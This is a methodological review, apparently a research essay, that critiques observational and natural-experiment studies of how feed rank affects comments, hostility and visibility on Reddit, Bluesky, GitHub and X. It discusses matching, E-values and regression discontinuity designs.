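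The underlying data and the slope of 0.064% per rank did not change. At that slope, the ratio of undesired to acceptable comments would rise by about 0.3% for a post that climbs five places. The matching analysis counts any change of up to 5% as no effect, and a post would have to climb about 76 places to exceed that. The matching therefore could not have detected the slope, so its null result is compatible with it.

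If its assumptions hold, the matching rules out a large jump in the undesired share when a post moves a short way up. It is less informative about the very top of the feed, because posts near rank 1 change places less often than those further down. The average therefore gives more weight to moves in the middle and lower parts of the feed, where a post is less likely to reach a huge new audience. The imprecise estimates for the first three places leave it possible that rank 1 attracts an unusually hostile crowd, which this analysis could easily miss.

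### From comments to rank

Chan and colleagues also used the same kind of matching in the other direction, with commenting as the treatment and movement in rank as the outcome. Posts that had gained more than 11 comments (the median) in the last ten minutes had 10.6% higher odds of rising in the next two minutes, and 11.6% lower odds of falling, than similar posts with 11 or fewer. For posts with at least 24 recent comments, the odds of rising were 11.4% higher and the odds of falling 17.8% lower, but only 14 of the 200 strata passed the checks, presumably because few quiet threads are otherwise similar to such busy ones.

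More comments also helped posts stay in the top 10. Having more than 11 recent comments raised a post's odds of being there at the next snapshot by 17.6%, and having at least 24 raised them by 28.2%. There was little evidence of a comparable effect on staying in the top 25 or top 50.

The undesired share of recent comments made little difference to a post's movement in the ranking. Chan and colleagues compared posts at or below the median share of 18.75% with posts above it, and then with posts at 31.25% or more. In both comparisons, the estimated probability that the effect was too small to matter was at least 97.98%. This suggests that the ranking responds to how much people comment but responds little to how they behave.

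However, a recent undesired share of at least 31.25% raised a post's odds of being in the top 10 two minutes later by 13.1%, with an interval from 5.3% to 21.9%. The abstract reports no significant evidence that undesired behaviour helps posts stay on the feed longer. That is accurate for the top 25 and the top 50 but leaves out this finding. It is one positive result among six comparisons, so it deserves some suspicion, but the regressions are consistent with it. When a thread's undesired share doubled, its odds of staying in the top 10 were 16.8% higher, compared with 2.6% for the top 50.

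Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the regression results cannot rule out a ranking designed to promote antisocial content. But an algorithm that did not favour arguments would also produce this pattern, because the biggest stories of the day stay in the top 10 for hours and start the most arguments.

### Would the rising posts have gained comments anyway?

Matching can only balance the variables it includes. The eight features do not include votes, and the appendix adds no measure of them. This is a serious omission because recent votes, which the researchers had measured, are a confounder. They are the strongest correlate of a rise in rank in the audit's own regressions, and they also predict new comments, even among posts with the same number of recent comments.

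The regression gives a rough idea of how much it could matter. A doubling of recent votes goes with 13.5% more comments, so the rising posts would need about 52% more recent votes than their matched controls for votes alone to produce the whole 8%. Votes vary so much on r/popular that a gap of 52% is only about 0.4 standard deviations on the logarithmic scale that the regressions use.

Score could also contribute. Other things equal, rising posts tend to have lower scores, and posts with lower scores gain more comments. If the rising posts had 23% more recent votes and 16% lower scores than their controls, the two gaps together would be enough to explain the result. It is unclear whether the gaps were that large, because the matching also balanced comment counts and rates, which partly stand in for votes. Adding the vote measures to the propensity model would settle the question.

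The negative coefficient on score is puzzling because having more votes should not lower a post's chances of staying near the top of a feed that ranks posts higher for votes. Doubling a post's score was associated with 48% lower odds of staying in the top 50 and 57% lower odds of staying in the top 10. Chan and colleagues call the result counterintuitive and suspect that score is correlated with something their models omit.

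Arithmetic may explain part of this. Under Reddit's old "hot" formula, a post's points depend on the logarithm of its net votes, so how fast it climbs depends on the percentage growth in those votes. A post with a score of 13,000 that gains 358 net votes grows by 2.8%, while a post with 26,000 that gains the same number grows by 1.4% and climbs about half as fast. With recent votes held fixed, a higher score therefore means a slower climb. It also tends to mean that the post has passed its peak, which would explain why fewer comments follow. Reddit may no longer use a similar formula, but the point about peaks holds for most rankings. If this explanation is right, the coefficient is not a problem for describing the feed, but it does point to a weakness in the matching, which accounts for how busy a thread is but not for whether interest in it is growing or fading.

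The control group makes this problem worse. The main text describes controls as posts that stayed at the same rank or fell. But the researchers merged each stay at a rank into one observation, so every observation began with a change of rank, except perhaps a post's first appearance in the top 100. Any other post that had not risen must have fallen. The 8% therefore appears to come mostly from comparing rising posts with falling ones, which are likely to differ in momentum as well as rank.

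### The balance threshold

Chan and colleagues accepted fairly large differences between the two groups even on the eight features they included. They measured these with the standardised difference, the gap between the two group averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* notes that sample size does not influence this measure, so a trivial gap does not look important just because the dataset is huge.

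The audit discarded strata only when the standardised difference exceeded 0.3. It cites earlier work for this limit, but other fields are often stricter. *Early Parenting Program as Intervention Strategy for Emotional Distress in First-Time Mothers* mentions published guidelines of 0.10 and 0.25 and notes that researchers have reached no consensus. In *The necessity of validity diagnostics when drawing causal inferences from observational data*, a drug-safety study, a whole analysis failed if the standardised difference for any one characteristic reached 0.1.

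The threshold matters because the estimated effect is small and some of the features strongly predict new comments. A doubling of recent commenting, for example, goes with 62% more new comments. If the treated posts were 0.3 standard deviations higher on the logarithm of that measure, the regression would predict about 27% more comments for them even if rank had no effect. At 0.1 standard deviations it would predict about 8% more, which equals the entire estimated effect. These are worst cases, because the threshold is only an upper limit on imbalance, most strata may have been much better balanced, and differences in opposite directions would partly cancel. But passing the check is weak reassurance, since a bias several times the size of the estimated effect could still pass.

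### One rank and five ranks

If a higher position causes more comments, posts that rise further should gain more comments. The estimated gains increase only slightly, from 8.00% to 10.19%, and their intervals overlap. If each rank added 8%, compounded, a rise of five ranks would add 47%.

The comparison between the one-rank and five-rank groups is weaker evidence against a causal effect than it seems. It could mean that the number of ranks hardly matters and that both figures mostly reflect what rising posts have in common. But the one-rank group includes every post that rose by at least one rank, so it contains the whole five-rank group, and posts on r/popular often jump several places at once. The stricter cutoff is also uncertain, since the main text gives it as five ranks and the appendix as three.

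The falling controls also narrow the expected difference between the one-rank and five-rank estimates. Suppose, using invented figures, that the one-rank group rose by 4 places on average, the five-rank group rose by 8, and the controls fell by 4. The treated posts would then end up 8 and 12 places above their controls. If 8 places produce an 8% effect, 12 places should produce about 12%, which is inside the interval for the five-rank estimate. The small difference between the estimates is therefore compatible with a real position effect. Because the controls fell, neither estimate measures the effect of moving up a single rank.

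The intervals are probably too narrow. The 234,510 observations come from at most 10,000 posts, an average of more than 23 per post, but the model has a term for each stratum and none for each post. It therefore treats repeated observations of one unusually popular thread as independent evidence.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

A standard way to put a number on this kind of doubt is the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced for medical studies. It is the size that a missing confounder's links to the treatment and to the outcome would both have to reach before they could account for the whole result. For an observed ratio RR above 1:

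E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The formula also works for ratios of counts, such as comment rates. For the one-rank effect, RR is 1.08:

E-value = 1.08 + √(1.08 × 0.08) = 1.08 + 0.29 = 1.37

A hidden trait could account for the whole 8% if, after matching on the eight features, it was 1.37 times as common among rising posts as among their matched controls and multiplied a post's comments by 1.37. If one of these associations was weaker, the other would have to be stronger. VanderWeele and Ding recommend also calculating an E-value for the end of the interval nearest to no effect. Here that limit is 5.76%, and its E-value is 1.30. The five-rank estimate is only slightly more robust, with E-values of 1.44 for the estimate and 1.35 for the limit.

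The E-value is calculated for the worst-case confounder of a given strength, and an ordinary one would cause less bias. When both associations are 1.37, a trait found in all the rising posts and 73% of the controls would account for the full 8%. A trait found in 41% of the rising posts and 30% of the controls would have equally strong associations but cause a bias of less than 4%.

Whether an E-value of 1.37 is large depends on the subject. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, advise against fixed cutoffs and suggest comparing the E-value with the associations of variables that the study measured. Votes are the obvious variable to use. A post one standard deviation above the average for recent votes has about nine times as many as a post one standard deviation below it. In the regression, that difference is associated with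 about 50% more comments, so the association between votes and comments easily exceeds 1.37. How strongly votes are associated with rising, among posts already matched on comments, is uncertain.

In one of VanderWeele and Ding's examples, breastfeeding was associated with a 20% lower risk of childhood leukaemia. A confounder with associations of 1.4 could have moved the confidence interval to include no effect, and they thought a confounder of that size "does not seem implausible". The r/popular estimate is similarly sensitive to confounding. It may be even less reliable, because VanderWeele and Mathur warn that when a study has not adjusted for three or four important known confounders, its data probably cannot yield a reasonable estimate at all. For a post on r/popular, possible confounders include votes, score, outside news and traffic from home feeds.

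A larger archive would not help much, because the E-value for the estimate depends on the size of the effect, and 8% is a small effect. The result for the opposite direction is just as fragile by this measure. A 10.6% increase in the odds of moving up corresponds to an E-value of about 1.45, or 1.29 with the square-root correction that *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives for outcomes that occur at least 15% of the time. But we have other reasons to believe that result, because platforms design trending feeds to respond to activity.

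A low E-value means that this study alone cannot establish an effect of rank. It is not evidence that rank has no effect, as VanderWeele and Ding stress. Some position effect is very likely, because people can hardly comment on posts they never see, but the true figure could be below or above 8%. The null result for the undesired share also calls for caution, because a hidden confounder can conceal an effect. If the threads that rose were slightly friendlier than their controls in some way that the matching did not account for, the comparison would not show a small rise in hostility at higher ranks.

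In their results, Chan and colleagues report "strong evidence that higher positions on the feed incur more comments", but they are more careful in their limitations. There they write that they cannot claim "true causality", because they have no true counterfactuals and may have missed confounders. They recommend controlled experiments to check the findings.

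## Other studies of posts and communities that feeds promoted

An observational study can weaken the link between a post's appeal and its rank by using a feed that ignores engagement when ranking posts. One such feed, Paper Skygest, lists posts about academic papers from the accounts a user follows, newest first. It runs on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. Greenwood and Garg (2026), in *Paper Skygest*, used the feed's logs to measure how often people like or repost a post at each position.

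For each user and post, the researchers recorded the highest position at which the post had appeared, and counted likes and reposts made within 30 seconds of the user opening the feed. Users were four times as likely to like a post that had appeared first as one that had never appeared above fifth. Reposts declined even more steeply with position, though there were only 1,046 of them, compared with 5,201 likes. A 30-second window favours the posts people reach first, but longer windows gave the same pattern.

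The feed does not rank posts by predicted likes, so an algorithm that puts the most likeable posts first cannot explain the gap. But the feed shows the newest posts first, so a post's position depends on its age. Greenwood and Garg give the example of someone who opens the feed to respond to a post about a paper that a friend has just made. The post is first because it is new, and the user would have liked it at any position. Older posts, which are further down, have also had more time to reach the same user through other Bluesky feeds, and a user who liked a post there cannot like it again.

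The mix of users also differs by position. Someone who checks the feed every hour sees most posts at or near the top, while someone who checks once a week sees them spread over the whole list. The averages pool all pairs of users and posts, so frequent visitors carry more weight at the top. If they also like posts more readily, the curve will be too steep. Greenwood and Garg conclude that only an experiment that varies the order of the feed could deal with this kind of confounding.

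### Communities whose posts reached r/popular

Likes are weak evidence about bad behaviour. After the r/popular audit, the closest observational evidence is *Understanding Community Resilience* (Chan, Lambert and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study that shares several of the audit's authors. It compared 6,306 posts that reached r/popular, from 1,320 subreddits, with posts from the same subreddit that did not. On average, the r/popular posts had 45 times as many comments, 42 times as many removed comments and 70 times as many newcomers.

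Comparing posts within a community holds its rules, moderators and size roughly constant, but does not control for the posts' latent quality. Much of the 45-fold gap would probably have existed without r/popular, and we cannot tell from the ratio how much.

Removed comments rose slightly less than comments did, so if the averages are taken at face value, the removed share was about 7% lower on r/popular threads (42 / 45 = 0.93). This is only a rough guide, because an average of ratios need not equal the ratio of two averages, but "42 times the removed comments" gives a very different impression on its own. *Community Resilience* (2022), a shorter study of the same feed, reported more comments, more authors and "especially" more removed comments on r/popular threads. That would suggest a higher removed share, which the 2024 averages don't support.

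The 2024 study by Chan and colleagues also followed whole communities over time. After one of a subreddit's posts reached r/popular, the median increase in its comment rate peaked at 85%, and the effects lasted about 12 hours. Following one community avoids comparing successful posts with unsuccessful ones, but outside events become a problem again, because they can make a community busier and send one of its posts to r/popular at the same time.

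The effects were shorter and weaker in subreddits with stricter moderation and in those that had appeared on r/popular before. Experience may help, though communities that keep reaching the feed probably differ from the rest in other ways. *Community Resilience* found that large subreddits were less affected than small ones, partly because the same number of extra comments is a smaller share of their usual traffic. A thousand extra comments double the traffic of a subreddit that usually gets a thousand a day, but add 1% to one that gets a hundred thousand. The effects also varied a great deal among subreddits of similar size.

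An older case study suggests why. For *Surviving an “Eternal September”* (2016), Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill interviewed participants in r/NoSleep, a horror fiction subreddit that had taken in a sudden and sustained wave of new members. The title refers to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, where new university students disrupted the forums every September until America Online connected its customers and the disruption became constant. r/NoSleep, by contrast, came through "without major incident". *Testing Our Theories About Surviving an “Eternal September”* (2017), a follow-up post by their research group, the Community Data Science Collective, credits preparation by the moderators, software that limited violations, and members' shared wish to protect the immersive fiction.

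Interviews can uncover mechanisms like these but don't measure them well. r/NoSleep is a single community with no comparison group, and members who hated the change and left are the hardest to find afterwards. The case shows that a large influx of newcomers doesn't always ruin a community, but not how much worse things would have been with fewer moderators.

### GitHub's trending page

The most careful of the community studies is about GitHub, a site where people develop software together, which is not strictly social media. GitHub's trending page lists 25 projects that have recently drawn attention. Maldeniya, Budak and colleagues (2020), in *Herding a Deluge of Good Samaritans*, recorded the page every three hours for seven months and found 1,107 cases of a project reaching the top five. They matched each case with five projects in the same programming language whose "stars" (public bookmarks)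 and "forks" (copies made by other users) had followed a similar path over the preceding week.

They then compared the 30 days before and after in two ways. The first was a plain before-and-after comparison of the trending projects. The second, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the matched controls:

effect = (after − before, trending projects) − (after − before, controls)

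Subtracting the controls' change removes what would have happened anyway, as long as both groups would have changed by the same amount without the trending page.

| | Change from before to after | Change relative to controls |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | +107% | +237% |
| Forks | +67% | +131% |
| Files edited per outside contributor | −37% | −10% |
| Code submissions by project members | −38% | −42% |
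| Outsiders' code changes that members accepted | +12% | no difference |

For stars, the before-and-after figure is smaller than the figure from the comparison with controls, because interest in the controls was collapsing over the same month while the trending projects kept growing. For the effort of each outsider, the before-and-after figure is far larger. Contributions became shallower in the controls too, so most of that 37% drop seems to accompany any burst of attention, whether or not the trending page plays a part. The rise in accepted changes disappears in the comparison with controls.

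The second column has its own bias. Maldeniya and colleagues drew their controls only from projects that never appeared on the trending page during the study. A project that was going to keep growing would quite likely have reached the page at some point, which would have ruled it out as a control. The controls therefore tend to be projects whose burst of growth died out, and this makes the page's effect look larger than it is. The matching also stops at the day before a project trended, although GitHub updates the page eight times a day. If a popular blog praises a project in the morning and the project trends by the afternoon, the attention from the blog's readers is counted as an effect of the trending page. Maldeniya and colleagues also acknowledge that they ignored the quality and purpose of projects when choosing controls.

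### Newcomers, moderators and contentious topics

These studies suggest how visibility could change behaviour as well as the amount of activity. A trending feed shows a post not only to members of its community, who know the rules, but also to outsiders, some of whom have never read the rules or don't care about them. More of the comments then break the rules. On GitHub, about 50% more outsiders took part in a project after it trended, but each did less. On r/popular, the number of newcomers increased more than the number of comments, so newcomers must have made up a larger share of the participants.

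The effect of such a change on the undesired share depends on how badly newcomers behave:

undesired share = newcomers' part of the comments × newcomers' rate + members' part × members' rate

Suppose, using invented percentages, that moderators remove 12% of newcomers' comments and 6% of members', and that newcomers normally write 20% of the comments. Moderators then remove 7.2% of all comments. If newcomers' share of comments grows in proportion to the r/popular figures (70 / 45, which count newcomers rather than their comments), it reaches about 31%, and the removed share rises to 7.9%. So even if newcomers are twice as likely to break the rules, a large influx raises the removed share by only about a tenth. Differences between the posts could easily hide an increase that small.

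The actual averages point slightly the other way. Perhaps newcomers behave no worse than members, since people can pick up a thread's tone by reading a few replies before writing their own. Or perhaps the posts that reach r/popular are milder than the rest of their community's posts, which would hide a real increase.

Removals also depend on how closely moderators watch busy threads and whether they can keep up. Volunteers can fall behind when their work gets more attention. In the GitHub study, project members took 30% longer to respond to reported issues and 42% longer to respond to proposed code changes after their projects trended.

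A study could separate these explanations by comparing newcomers and members in the same thread before and after it reached r/popular. If the mix of people is responsible, each group's removal rate should stay about the same while the overall rate changes. If moderators have become stricter, both groups' rates should rise, even among comments that a classifier scores as equally toxic. The comparison needs these toxicity scores because both rates could also rise if the thread had turned nasty.

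The topic of a promoted post may have been contentious from the start. In a study of political hostility on Reddit, Hanley and Durumeric found that within individual subreddits, comments on articles from unreliable news sites were 32% more likely to be toxic than comments on articles from reliable ones. Choosing a comparison post from the same community therefore doesn't account for this difference, which is several times larger than the one in the worked example above. They also found that users in more toxic subreddits were more likely to comment on unreliable sources, so a feed that ranks posts higher when they get more comments would tend to promote posts from those sources in those subreddits.

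### Audits of amplification on X

Researchers studying X, formerly Twitter, have mostly examined the reverse question of whether the ranking favours hostile or unreliable posts. In *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content*, Corsi (2023) used about 2.7 million tweets on COVID-19 and climate change from two weeks in January 2023, when Twitter had just begun to give researchers each tweet's view count. He compared tweets linking to websites with poor credibility ratings with tweets linking to well-rated ones. To make the comparison fairer, he sorted the tweets into 16 groups, using four levels of engagement and four levels of follower count, and compared tweets within each group.

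The low-credibility tweets about COVID-19 had 19.2% more views, and those about climate change had 95.8% more. Nearly all of the difference came from the group of accounts with the most followers and the most engagement. That group has no upper limit, so an account just above the cutoff and one with millions of followers are counted as similar. If the biggest promoters of the unreliable sites had larger audiences, the gap would appear however the feed ranked tweets.

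Holding engagement constant creates a subtler problem, because engagement depends on views. Suppose two tweets each have a total of 100 likes and replies. If 2% of viewers engaged with the first and 1% with the second, the first had 5,000 views and the second 10,000. The second looks 100% "amplified", but only because a smaller share of its viewers engaged. The low-credibility tweets may have had more views at the same level of engagement for this reason, without extra promotion by the algorithm.

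For related reasons, dividing an account's views by its followers, a common shortcut, fails to measure how much a feed promoted the account. Two accounts may each have 100,000 followers, but on a given day 10,000 of the first account's followers may open the app and 30,000 of the second's. A purely chronological feed could then give the second account three times as many views per follower. Views also come from searches, links on other sites and retweets by people with many followers.

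A sudden jump in views is also weak evidence that a feed promoted an account. If a celebrity's views double in the week they endorse a presidential candidate, the platform may have changed its ranking, but the endorsement would also have sent people to the account. Greenwood and Garg faced a mild form of this problem on Bluesky. People liked 0.56 more posts about papers in the week after they first used the Paper Skygest feed than in the week before. The researchers also checked the share of likes that went to such posts, in case people had become more active in general, and found that it rose by 3.5 percentage points. That rules out a general burst of activity as the explanation, but not a new interest in research that led people to both the feed and the papers.

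A better design compares two feeds for the same person at the same moment, so neither the user's tastes nor the day's news can explain a difference between them. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the February 2023 feeds of 806 Americans, for whom earlier researchers had saved both the algorithmic and the chronological timeline. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from the algorithm than left-leaning ones, whatever the user's politics. In a balanced subsample of 376 people, tweets from Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 algorithmic ones.

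The advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for attention from Musk, verification status and posting style. Accounts gained visibility if they posted more agitating content or if Musk replied to or retweeted them. This makes political bias in the ranking formula a less likely explanation, but the cause of the remaining pattern is still unclear. Musk may have replied to certain accounts because the algorithm had shown them to him. Agitating posts may have ranked higher because of their tone, or because users reacted to them, as would happen in any feed that ranks posts by engagement.

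The two studies also conflict over verified accounts. Corsi found a much wider gap in views between unreliable and reliable links among accounts with Twitter's old verification badge, and suggested that the badge may have helped misinformation spread. In Efstratiou and colleagues' data from a month later, accounts with that badge tended to lose visibility when the algorithm was on. The samples differ, but this result makes it more likely that the gap in views came from the size of the accounts' audiences. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) also found that the algorithmic timeline showed less news, but of higher quality, than the other timeline. The case that the ranking favoured unreliable sources is therefore weaker than Corsi's figures suggest.

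In more recent audits, the feed's effect depends on the user. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) used AI agents as stand-ins for users to compare X's For You feed with its chronological Following feed. For You contained 36.9% more polarising content for left-leaning users, with a smaller increase for right-leaning ones. For some types of content, the effect went in opposite directions for the two groups. An average over all users can therefore hide such differences, and it depends on who is in the sample. About 77% of the people in the 2023 data leaned left, which is why Efstratiou and colleagues built their balanced subsample.

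Even a perfect comparison of the chronological and algorithmic feeds would not isolate the effect of rank, because the two feeds also draw on different posts. The chronological feed shows only accounts the user follows, while in 2023 the algorithmic feed drew about half of its candidate posts from other accounts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists the ranking weights as one of several places where a skew could arise. The others, which are not ranking in the narrow sense, are the sources of candidate posts, paid verification, and channels that X curates itself.

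Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, argue that records of what spread cannot show how much was due to human attention and how much to the recommender's design. They rebuilt X's ranking from the code it released in 2023 and ran it on simulated users. Changing the weights on likes, replies and other reactions did little to reduce the exposure of low-credibility tweets relative to others, and sometimes increased it. Holding a tweet back until its predicted replies and quotes were high enough reduced their relative exposure more. Unlike an outside audit, a simulation can change one component at a time, but its results depend on how accurately it models people's reactions. X has also replaced the formula that the 2023 audits describe. The weights it published in August 2026 cut the value of a predicted reply from 13.5 to 5.0.

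## Natural experiments with ranking scores, trends and list order

In most of the studies so far, a post's visibility depended on how people had already reacted to it. A natural experiment uses an occasion when something unrelated to a post's appeal, such as an accident of timing or a software release, changed how many people saw it. The posts that gained visibility should then be no more appealing, on average, than those that did not. This removes selection bias even from traits that nobody has recorded, which matching cannot do reliably.

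Researchers can usually tell from the data whether the event changed what people saw. Determining whether it also affected engagement in some other way is harder, and most doubts about the studies below concern that possibility.

### Near-ties in Reddit's ranking

Moehring found a natural experiment in Reddit's old published code. If two neighbouring posts have "hot" scores of 2.31 and 2.30, the gap of 0.01 amounts to about 2% more net votes, or a difference in age of seven and a half minutes. Their scores are almost equal, but one post gets the full advantage of the higher slot. A regression discontinuity design compares cases just above and just below a cutoff like this one.

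The quantity that decides which side of the cutoff a case falls on is the running variable. Here it is the gap between two scores:

gap = the post's hot score − its neighbour's hot score

A post with a positive gap should sit above its neighbour, and a post with a negative gap below it. The design assumes that the number of comments a post would get at any given rank changes smoothly with the gap, including at zero. Since the chance of holding the higher slot jumps at zero, a jump in comments there can be attributed to rank.

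The idea comes from advertising. Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015), in *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators*, applied it to the scores Google used to order advertisements. Moehring knows of no earlier use on a social media feed.

The data are about 31,000 snapshots of the front pages of Reddit news communities, which the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine happened to save. Each snapshot lists the top 25 posts with their votes and ages, and a separate archive supplies the comments that followed. Moehring was mainly interested in r/politics, where an average post on the front page drew 12 comments in the next 20 minutes, and added communities on sport, technology, business and other subjects to make the estimates more precise. The estimation went as follows:

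1. Rebuild each post's hot score from the votes and age in the snapshot.
2. For two neighbouring ranks, such as 1 and 2, calculate each post's gap.
3. Discard posts whose gap is smaller than 0.05 in either direction.
4. On each side of zero, fit a straight line that relates the gap to the logarithm of one plus the comments in the next 20 minutes, using only posts within a chosen distance of the cutoff.
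5. Extend both lines to zero. The difference in their heights is the estimated effect of the higher rank.

Moehring repeated this for all 24 pairs of neighbouring ranks on the page.

Moehring drops the closest ties, although they are the best comparisons, because the rebuilt scores contain errors. Reddit added noise to the vote counts it displayed to deter manipulation, and it served stored copies of votes and rankings that could be slightly out of date. When two posts are nearly tied, a small error can put them in the wrong order. Excluding a band of 0.05 removes pairs that differ by less than about 12% in votes or 37 minutes in age. The estimate then depends on extending the straight lines across the gap, although Moehring reports similar results with wider and narrower bands.

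Some pairs outside the band are still in the wrong order. Their rate does not fall as the gap grows, which suggests that vote noise does not cause them. These mismatches make the estimate understate the effect of rank. If, hypothetically, crossing zero raised a post's chance of holding the higher slot from 10% to 90%, the jump in comments would reflect only about 80% of that effect.

If the order of two nearly tied posts is effectively random, traits that a post had before the snapshot should not jump at zero either. Moehring tested for jumps in vote score, age, hour of posting, and the publisher's political slant and credibility, and nearly all the estimates were statistically insignificant. These checks omit the most useful trait, the number of comments the post already had, even though the snapshots record it. That number is a better indicator of how much people want to reply than the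 publisher's slant is.

Comparing near-tied posts also deals fairly well with momentum, which was a serious weakness of the matching in the r/popular audit. A snapshot taken at an arbitrary moment catches some fast-rising posts just before they overtake a neighbour and others just after, so there are rising posts on both sides of the cutoff. The balance may not be perfect, because if the higher slot brings extra votes, a rising post pulls away faster and spends less time narrowly ahead than it spent narrowly behind. That would leave slightly too many rising posts on the lower-ranked side and make the effect of rank look too small.

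### The top slot and the slots below it

The coefficient for moving from rank 2 to rank 1 was 0.362 on a logarithmic scale (standard error 0.139), which corresponds to an increase of 43.6%. An ordinary regression, which does not adjust for the posts' appeal, gave 0.892, or about 144%. The table converts some of Moehring's estimates into percentages, with approximate intervals calculated from the standard errors.

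| Move | Ordinary regression | Regression discontinuity | 95% interval for the discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | +144% | +44% | +9% to +89% |
| 3 to 2 | +28% | +27% | +16% to +39% |
| 4 to 3 | +16% | +18% | +10% to +28% |
| 6 to 5 | +7% | +12% | +6% to +19% |
| 9 to 8 | +4% | +8% | +1% to +16% |
| 10 to 9 | +4% | +4% | −1% to +9% |
| 11 to 10 | +4% | +8% | +2% to +13% |
| 13 to 12 | +2% | +5% | 0% to +10% |
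| 21 to 20 | 0% | −3% | −7% to 0% |

Moehring writes that ordinary regression "substantially overestimates" the effect of position, particularly towards the top, but the estimates support this only for the top slot. The two methods agree almost exactly on the move from rank 3 to rank 2, and ordinary regression gives the smaller estimate at 15 of the 24 ranks, including every rank from 3 to 8. None of these differences is large compared with its margin of error, but six in a row make a general overestimate hard to believe.

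The small differences add up when the estimates for successive ranks are multiplied together. A climb from rank 25 to rank 2 multiplies a post's comments by about 3.6 according to the discontinuity and by 2.9 according to the ordinary regression. For a climb from rank 25 to rank 1, the figures are 5.2 and 7.0, so the ordinary regression now gives the larger estimate.

A likely reason is that the top story in a news community often has far more votes than anything below it, so comparing it with the runner-up is a poor test of position. Further down, scores are probably closer together, so neighbouring posts are similar even without a special study design. Other biases there, such as those from differences in age, may outweigh the bias from differences in appeal.

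Selection bias may not explain all of the difference between 144% and 44%. The discontinuity measures the effect only for stories that were almost tied for first place, while the ordinary regression also covers stories that led by a wide margin. If the top slot helps those dominant stories more, part of the difference reflects a real difference in the effect.

The effect seems to vary. Moehring trained a simple recommender system to guess which publishers each r/politics user preferred, then estimated the effect of rank 1 separately for users whose preferred publisher had narrowly reached it and users whose preferred publisher had narrowly missed it. The effects were about 125% and 97%, compared with 86% for users with no clear preference. All three are well above the main estimate of 44%, but they come from one community and use a window around the cutoff twice as wide, which includes less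 evenly matched pairs. The main estimate changes little with the width of the window, so position may matter more in r/politics than in quieter communities.

The 44% estimate is less exact than it looks. Fitting flat lines instead of sloping ones lowers the coefficient for the top slot to 0.217, or 24%, with a standard error larger than the estimate. The percentage also applies to "comments plus one" rather than to comments. If a post would have drawn 4 comments at rank 2, a 43.6% rise in comments plus one gives it 6.2 comments at rank 1, a gain of 55%. For a post that would have drawn 19, the gain is 46%. The percentages are less informative lower on the page, where many posts draw no comments in 20 minutes.

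Moehring uses a model of commenting to convert these estimates into the probability that a reader sees the post at each rank. If everyone who opens the feed sees the top post, the estimates imply that about 70% see the second, 27% the tenth and 19% the twenty-fifth. These figures are reliable only if a post's position doesn't affect how readers respond once they see it.

These numbers come from the July 2023 draft. Moehring (2024) kept the discontinuity in a retitled version, *Personalization, Engagement, and Content Quality on Social Media*, which Moehring's research page lists as under revision for *Management Science*.

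### Hashtags that trended artificially

Schlessinger and colleagues studied what posts gain by reaching a trending feed at all, which can't be measured from swaps between ranks 1 and 2. They used Twitter, where the trending topics page showed everyone in a region the same list of up to 50 hashtags and phrases. To rule out the influence of outside events, they chose hashtags that had trended artificially, 418 from Turkey in July 2019 and 75 from India during that year's general election.

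After removing the tweets that belonged to the campaigns themselves, they sorted the rest by how the writer had probably come across the hashtag. If an account the writer followed had already used it, they counted the writer as exposed through the network. If not, they assumed that the writer had seen it on the trending page. They then modelled the number of tweets in each five-minute interval:

log(expected tweets) = hashtag baseline + λ × trending + time trend + change in the time trend after trending + β × tweets from people exposed through the network

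The coefficient λ measures the jump in new tweets when a hashtag starts to trend. It was 0.823 in Turkey, which corresponds to an increase of about 128%, and 0.506 in India, or about 66%. The paper summarises this as a rise of 60 to 130% within five minutes, but these hashtags were drawing so few new tweets that the increase came to about one extra tweet a minute.

The time trends matter because a platform picks hashtags that are already rising. Tweets were increasing before the hashtags trended, so the estimated effect of the trending page is only the jump above that slope. If use of a hashtag was accelerating, a straight slope would be too low at the moment of trending, and the estimated effect would include some of the acceleration. Precise timing data help with this problem. The researchers knew when each hashtag started trending to within five minutes in Turkey, but only to within an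 hour in India. When they dropped the uncertain hour from the Indian data, the estimate hardly changed, at 69%, but its 95% interval ran from about −8% to +211%.

The exposure measure is the weakest part of the study, and it can err in both directions. The study counts people as having seen the trending page even if they found a hashtag through search or through a tweet that Twitter's algorithm recommended from an account they did not follow. It also counts people whose connections are missing from the follower data. These errors inflate the page's estimated effect.

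The opposite mistake, missing people who saw the hashtag on the trending page, may be more common in India. The measure treats every follower of an account as exposed the moment it tweets, although followers don't read everything an account posts. One party account had 17.4 million followers, and a single tweet from it was enough to exclude them all from the people the trending page might have reached. Only 2.5% of the Indian users counted as exposed through the page. About another 16% tweeted after exactly one account they followed had used the hashtag, and some of them may have noticed it on the page instead.

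The effect also faded quickly. In both countries, tweets more or less stopped rising once a hashtag was trending. Part of this could be an artefact, because the measure attributes people to the trending page only if they follow nobody who has used the hashtag. As the hashtag spreads, fewer such people remain, so the measured effect can shrink even if the page still works.

The study's only result on position within the list is that reaching the top 10 added about 4% to the effect of being on the list. All 418 Turkish hashtags reached the top 10, but only 89 entered the top 50 and the top 10 at different times, so the estimate comes entirely from those 89. The interval runs from roughly −35% to +69%, so the data are compatible with a sizeable advantage for the top 10 or with none.

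People who came to a hashtag through the trending page tended to be less active and to follow fewer accounts than people who came through the network. In India, about 40% of the trending-page group's followers had not seen the hashtag before, compared with 20% for the network group. A trending list evidently brings in different people, as the studies of newcomers on Reddit and GitHub also suggest. Schlessinger and colleagues did not measure how those people behaved.

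### A News tab for iPhones

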